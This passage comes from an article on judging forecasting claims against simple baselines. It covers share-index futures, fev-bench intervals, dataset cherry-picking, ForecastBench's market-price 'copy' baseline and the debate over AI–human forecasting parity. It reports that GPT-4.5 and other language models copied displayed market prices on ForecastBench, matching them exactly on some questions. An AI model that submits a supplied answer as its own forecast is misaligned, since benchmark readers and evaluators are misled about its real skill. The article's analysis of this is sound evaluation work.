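| Nasdaq, 5 minutes | 80% | 11 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| S&P, 5 minutes | 80% | 11 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Nasdaq, 30 minutes | 80% | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

When the probability was below about 60 percent, even the forecaster that knew the process rarely passed. A 60 percent chance of predicting the next minute's direction would be a huge advantage in a real market, so the study can't rule out smaller but still valuable signals. The required gain of 0.5 percent can also hide weak signals. If errors are roughly normal, a forecast of ideal size needs a correlation of about 0.1 with the actual changes to reach that gain, so a network with a correlation of 0.05 would fail however much data the study had. Upadhyay also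 estimated what a trader might have earned by following each forecast's direction, and in 60 percent of the Nasdaq settings the upper limit exceeded the cost of trading.

The networks did recover part of the strongest signals. At 5 minutes and 80 percent repetition, they reduced absolute error, relative to the no-change forecast, by a third to a half as much as the forecaster that knew the process did. Much of the failure in the table comes from the strict squared-error condition. At 30 minutes, TiRex and Chronos-2 were worse than the no-change forecast.

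The study covers two closely related markets, and apart from Kronos, Upadhyay trained none of the networks on financial data. The registration is weaker than one held by an independent registry. The logs are Upadhyay's own, earlier versions of the plan no longer exist, and summary statistics of the blind returns appeared on screen before the freeze. An AI coding agent, not a human reviewer, audited the results. These weaknesses would matter more if the study had reported a success, because they mostly create chances to favour a model.

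For these inputs, the networks' errors were clearly higher than the baseline's, with intervals that excluded a tie. It is still unknown whether the forecasts contain a weak signal that a better method could extract.

### Intervals across many tasks

When a benchmark has many tasks, one model's lead over another may depend on which tasks were included. To check this for *fev-bench*, Shchur and colleagues resample tasks instead of dates. They draw 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recompute the results for each pair of models. They do this 1,000 times and use the middle 95 percent of the values as an interval for the share of tasks on which one model beats the other, and another for its average reduction in error.

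If the first interval excludes 50 percent, or the second excludes zero, the difference is unlikely to depend on the choice of tasks. When two models are about equally good, the interval for the win share extends roughly 10 points either way, so winning 55 of 100 tasks is weak evidence that one model is better. Shchur and colleagues don't give separate intervals for each model's overall score, because those intervals don't account for both models facing the same hard tasks.

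Chronos-2's lead over every other model was significant on forecasts of the whole range of outcomes. TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 were too close to separate, and either could come second with a different selection of tasks. Shchur and colleagues chose this method over the Nemenyi test, a common alternative based on average ranks, because the Nemenyi test often misses real differences and doesn't show their size.

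The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because the resampling treats related tasks as independent. Fifteen of the 100 tasks come from one collection of cloud-monitoring data, and four use the same electricity-transformer measurements at different frequencies. Resampling whole data sources instead of single tasks would account for this. The method also treats each task's error as exact, although that error is an average over at most 20 forecast origins, and over only one for the largest datasets. A retailer choosing a model to forecast its own sales would need an interval based on many forecast origins in its own sales data.

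## Reporting the comparison

A fair comparison can still mislead once someone writes it up. In an invented example, a utility company tests a neural network on hourly electricity demand. At midnight on every day of 2025, the network forecasts the next 24 hours, and its mean absolute error over the year is 30 megawatts. Repeating the midnight value gives an error of 75, copying the same hour from the previous day gives 40, and copying the same hour from a week earlier gives 36. The company could describe the result like this:

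> Our network cuts forecast error by 60 percent compared with a naive baseline.

The arithmetic is right, but the baseline repeats the demand at midnight, when most people are asleep, through the following afternoon. A fair account of the same test is longer:

> At midnight on each day of 2025, the network forecast the next 24 hours of demand, with a mean absolute error of 30 megawatts. The baseline copied demand from the same hour a week earlier, the best of three copying rules on 2024 data, and had an error of 36 megawatts. The ratio of the network's error to the baseline's was 0.83 (95 percent interval 0.78 to 0.89). It was 0.70 over the first six hours of the forecast, 0.95 over the last six, and 1.20 in the four weeks after a large factory closed.

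The gain over the best simple rule is 17 percent, but most of it disappears by the evening. The company also learns that it should rely on the shifted baseline for a few weeks after a sudden change in demand.

### What a reader needs

A report should define its baseline with a formula or an exact phrase, such as "the value 168 hours before the target", because forecasters use "naive" for the last value, for the value one season earlier and, in Naive2, for a method with fitted seasonal factors. It should also state whether the season length was specified in advance or detected by software, because a forecast that copies the value from one season earlier can do much worse when software has to detect the season first.

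The report should next state which baselines the analyst tried, and which data and error measure the analyst used to choose among them. The table should also include the test scores of the rejected baselines, one row each, so that a reader who distrusts the choice can compare the model with another baseline.

A reader needs to know the test's first and last forecast origins, the number of origins, the spacing between them and the horizon. "Tested on 14 days of exchange rates" could mean one origin or fourteen. The reader also needs the download date if the data get revised, and the date each pretrained network's training data ends, to check for leakage.

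A report should give error ratios by horizon and by kind of series, with intervals. On Haugland and colleagues' industrial data, TimesFM-3 gained far less on offshore drilling than on average, and an engineer on a drilling rig needs the drilling figure. The report should also include outright failures. For example, a company whose market has stopped growing needs to know that TimesFM-3 wrongly forecast a decline on simulated series of that kind.

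Code lets other people rerun the test, but a file of the individual forecasts is often more useful. If each row holds the series, origin, target date, forecast and outcome, a reader can compute a different error measure or add a missing baseline in minutes, without the hardware to run the network.

### Datasets tried and dropped

A report can follow all of this advice and still mislead if its author left out the datasets where the model did badly. To measure how much this can matter, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ran thirteen methods on thirteen benchmark datasets. The methods ranged from the seasonal-naive forecast and exponential smoothing to neural networks. For each one, they looked for the small group of datasets that made it rank highest.

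Published studies commonly use four datasets. Depending on which four are chosen, six of the thirteen methods could come first and ten could finish in the top three.

| Datasets reported | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | not stated | 77% |

Thirteen datasets allow 715 different groups of four, so a method with only a few good results can look good on some group. TCN, a neural network that ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, could still look best on a well-chosen group of six. Across all thirteen, exponential smoothing and a network called NHITS had the best median rank, and exponential smoothing's rank varied less. Testing on six datasets instead of three lowered the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40 percent.

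The study is two years old and includes no pretrained forecasters, so its exact percentages describe an earlier generation of methods. The choice of datasets still affects results, though, even without dishonesty. Roque and colleagues count a small random selection as cherry-picking too, since it can be as unrepresentative as a deliberate one. Many authors reuse the datasets from the paper whose method they want to beat.

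The remedy is to list every dataset the analyst ran, with a reason for each one left out of the results. Some reasons are good, such as a licence that forbids publication. If a method crashed or ran out of time on a dataset, the dataset can stay in the table with a substitute score for that method, as in *fev-bench*. With results for each dataset, a reader can also drop one dataset at a time and see whether the winner changes.

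### ForecastBench and a price anyone could copy

ForecastBench is a public benchmark on which AI systems and people estimate the probability of future events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, publishes the forecasts and the scoring code, so an outsider was able to compute a baseline that the leaderboard leaves out.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design. Every question concerns an event that hasn't happened when the forecasts are due, which rules out memorised answers. The organisers generate some questions from databases, for example whether an economic figure will be higher on a certain date. They take the others, called market questions, from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, for example whether a person will walk on Mars by 2030. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens,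 so a price of 36 cents on a one-dollar contract implies a forecast of about 36 percent.

The organisers prepare the questions and record each market's price ten days before the forecasts are due, to leave time for a survey of human forecasters. Many of the AI systems see this price with the question, as the human participants did. Submitting this price unchanged is a last-value forecast of the market's probability, which requires no fitted parameters and no thought about the event.

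In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that several language models had copied market prices. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. Its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994. The correlation alone is weaker evidence of copying, because many market prices are near 0 or 100 percent and any sensible forecaster would be close to them, but the exact matches are hard to explain another way. GPT-4.5 outperformed the other language models, including newer ones, on market questions.

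#### How the score works

The Brier score is the squared error of a probability. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.7 and it happens, the score is $(0.7-1)^2=0.09$. To allow for hard questions, the organisers subtract the market's own Brier score on the same question. Let $a$ be a forecaster's average difference from the market, so that a negative $a$ is better than the market, and let $C$ be the market's average Brier score over all the market questions. The leaderboard then reports the Brier Index:

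$$\text{index}=100\left(1-\sqrt{a+C}\right)$$

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores about 50. A forecaster who always submits the market price that the organisers subtract has $a=0$. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis posted on a forum in August, put $C$ at 0.0769, which gives that forecaster an index of 72.26.

However, the organisers subtract the price as it stood on the day the forecasts were due, while participants saw a price ten days older. On 3,175 questions with both prices, Dominus found a Brier score of 0.0767 for the newer price and 0.0843 for the older one. Adding the difference of 0.0076 to $C$ gives an index of 70.93 for copying the displayed price. A participant who scores lower would have done better by copying it.

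The table shows the results on market questions as of August 2026. The last column is each index converted back into squared error and divided by the copy's squared error.

| Forecaster | Index | Error ratio to the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50 percent | about 50 | 2.96 |
| The benchmark's own models, without the price | 51.5 | 2.78 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 | 1.20 |
| Copy of the displayed price | 70.93 | 1.00 |
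| Copy of the price on the due date | 72.26 | 0.91 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 75.6 | 0.70 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 | 0.65 |

Superforecasters are people with consistently excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The rows for the benchmark's own models come from a clean experiment in which the Institute runs these models twice on identical questions, once with the price and once without. Over 2,916 pairs of forecasts in 30 runs, having the price improved 29 of the runs, by a median of about 16 points. Without it, the models did little better than answering 50 percent every time. With it, their squared error was still about 20 percent higher than if they had submitted the price unchanged.

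Readers who see only the 68.1 on a leaderboard would infer considerable skill. The same can happen whenever developers include a strong forecast in a model's input, as with the volatility estimate in Upadhyay's study of share-index futures.

#### How many entries beat the price

Dominus resampled the questions 2,000 times to get an interval for $a$ for each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction that limits the false discovery rate to 5 percent, 442 entries did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better. Without the correction, 437 did significantly worse. The uncorrected count is probably lower because it uses two-sided 95 percent intervals, which are stricter than the corrected one-sided tests when this many entries clearly fail.

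Two entries came close to beating the price: Cassi AI's system, with a p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters, with 0.017. After correcting for 527 tests, an entry would need a p-value of about 0.0001 to count as a winner. Dominus argues that the correction shouldn't apply to these two, since other people had named them before the analysis began. This argument is good for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference since 2024. It is weaker for Cassi AI's system, because the Institute singled it out in July for its high rank on the same leaderboard, and the correction is meant to account for picking the top entry from a long list.

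The superforecasters' result has a different weakness, since it covers only 57 resolved questions. Their Brier score on those questions was 0.0830, against 0.1003 for the newer market price, a ratio of 0.83. The index implies a ratio of 0.78 because it applies the same absolute gap to a pool of easier questions. Reporting both the raw scores and the index would let readers see the difference.

### Two prices, two reference points

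The ten-day gap complicates any claim to have beaten the market. If market prices are martingales, the older price's extra error equals the average squared change in price over the ten days. That extra error is 0.0076, and its square root is 0.087, so prices typically moved by about 9 percentage points between the day the organisers wrote the questions and the day the forecasts were due. A participant who only read the question could not know about those moves.

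Dominus reports that 442 entries did worse than the price they were shown, but the test compares them with the newer price. An exact copy of the displayed price would score 0.0076 worse than the newer one on average, and over a few thousand questions that difference could be statistically significant. So some of the 442 may have done as well as the price they were shown. By the published index values, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries (75 percent) scored no better than a copy of the displayed price, and 239 (88 percent) scored no better than the newer one. The other 35 entries in the second group beat the displayed price but not the newer one. Unlike the 442, these counts ignore sampling error.

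The Institute told Dominus that it uses the newer price because systems on this leaderboard have tools and can look up the market price on the due date themselves. The newer price is the right baseline for such a system, but the older one is right for a model that only reads the question. The leaderboard contains both kinds, and outside teams don't publish what their systems received. A fair report therefore gives both prices and identifies which one applies to each entry. It should also avoid accusing anyone of copying. For some anonymous entries, up to two thirds of the forecasts lie within half a percentage point of a market price, but a system could have produced such forecasts by finding the live price, adjusting the old one or reasoning well about an almost settled question.

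About half of the market questions have a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100, so a single average mostly describes events that are nearly settled according to the market price. Forecasters generally do best relative to the market when its price is close to 50 percent. The difference between the extreme groups is about twice the superforecasters' entire margin over the market. Scores for each price range would show this difference, just as error ratios for each kind of series show such differences in a forecasting study.

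The index also needs a date, because a score can change without any new forecasts. In April 2026, the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Copying the due-date price would have scored 76.3, more than the best AI system. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although they had made all their forecasts on a single day in July 2024. Their average difference from the market, $a=-0.0173$, had not changed. The score fell because $C$ rose by 37 percent as harder questions joined the pool. Reporting $a$ next to the index avoids this problem, since $a$ changes only when more of a forecaster's questions resolve.

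### The dispute over human parity

Whether AI systems forecast as well as the best people is a separate question from whether either group improves on the price. The claim that AI systems match the best people appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The highest-ranked AI system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several language models. It was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. A test of whether it was more accurate than the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, so the data couldn't distinguish any of the three from the superforecasters.

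The post lists several caveats. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, and the statistical method that links them to newer forecasts becomes less reliable with time. The scores may shift as more questions resolve. Many of the intervals overlap so much that, according to the Institute, the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

A high p-value can't establish parity, however, because a short test can produce one even when the forecasters differ in skill. Converted to the index, the intervals from Dominus on market questions run from about 72.6 to 79.6 for the superforecasters and from 73.3 to 80.9 for Cassi AI's system. The AI system leads by one point, but the data are compatible with a lead of several points for either side.

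Good Judgment published *Not So Fast* eight days after the Institute's post. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a financial interest in the result of the comparison. Its main objection is that a set of AI systems that keeps improving is compared with a human score fixed in July 2024. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone, with little chance to update their forecasts, and the company says that teams consistently do better than individuals. It adds that the July post doesn't mention the copying of market prices.

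The Institute lists the same weakness about dates, so that objection doesn't depend on who makes it. The company was less strict in April, when the frozen score was in its favour. It called the superforecasters' lead on market questions commanding, based on the same 2024 forecasts, although it noted that the comparison was an extrapolation. Its argument about teams is plausible, but nobody has tested superforecaster teams on this benchmark, so the size of any gain is unknown.

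*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by Vaticinus Research, gives some evidence on whether the AI systems know more than the market. It reports that, over 25 ForecastBench rounds, leading language models added almost nothing to the price and larger models did no better, while the superforecasters added far more in their one round. The paper compares language models in general with the best human forecasters, so it doesn't rule out that a specialised system such as Cassi AI's adds something. Like Good Judgment, Vaticinus is in the forecasting business.

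The cleanest way to compare human and AI forecasters is to have both forecast the same events at the same time. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs such a contest. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. The contest is better evidence than the July post that the teams were roughly equal in summer 2026, because it needs no adjustment for different questions.

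The Institute planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Meanwhile, the claim has been repeated without some of its qualifications. In November, the blogger Scott Alexander, who had recently talked to people at the Institute, cited the July post to support the statement that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance". The July post argued for "equal" and warned against "beat", though Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, also cites a separate result from a Metaculus competition. The new round will replace the old human score, but the comparison will still need the copy's score, which depends only on the questions and the price.

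### Ten questions for a reviewer

These questions apply to any claim that a model beats a simple baseline, or the reverse. If an answer is bad, the claim may still be true, but the reader can't tell whether it is.

| Question | What a bad answer looks like |
|---|---|
| Which past value does the baseline copy, at every horizon? | "We used a naive baseline." |
| How did the authors choose the baseline? | "Earlier papers use it", or they picked it after seeing the test scores. |
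| Could a forecaster have had every input at the forecast origin? | The baseline for a seven-day forecast copies yesterday's value. |
| If the input already contains a forecast, what does copying it score? | The report gives only the model's score with the market price in its input. |
| Did both sides forecast the same cases, from after the network's training data ends? | A human score from 2024 stands beside an AI score from 2026, and the two share no questions. |
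| Did the rivals get as much tuning as the favoured method? | The new network had 40 trials and the rivals ran on default settings. |
| Does the error measure suit the decision, and does the winner change under another? | A MASE below 1 appears as proof of beating the baseline. |
| What is the error ratio at each horizon and on each kind of series, with an interval? | One average covers everything, with no interval. |
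| Which datasets, models and settings did the authors try and leave out? | "We report representative datasets." |
| Can a reader recompute the result from published forecasts and code? | "Code is available on request." |
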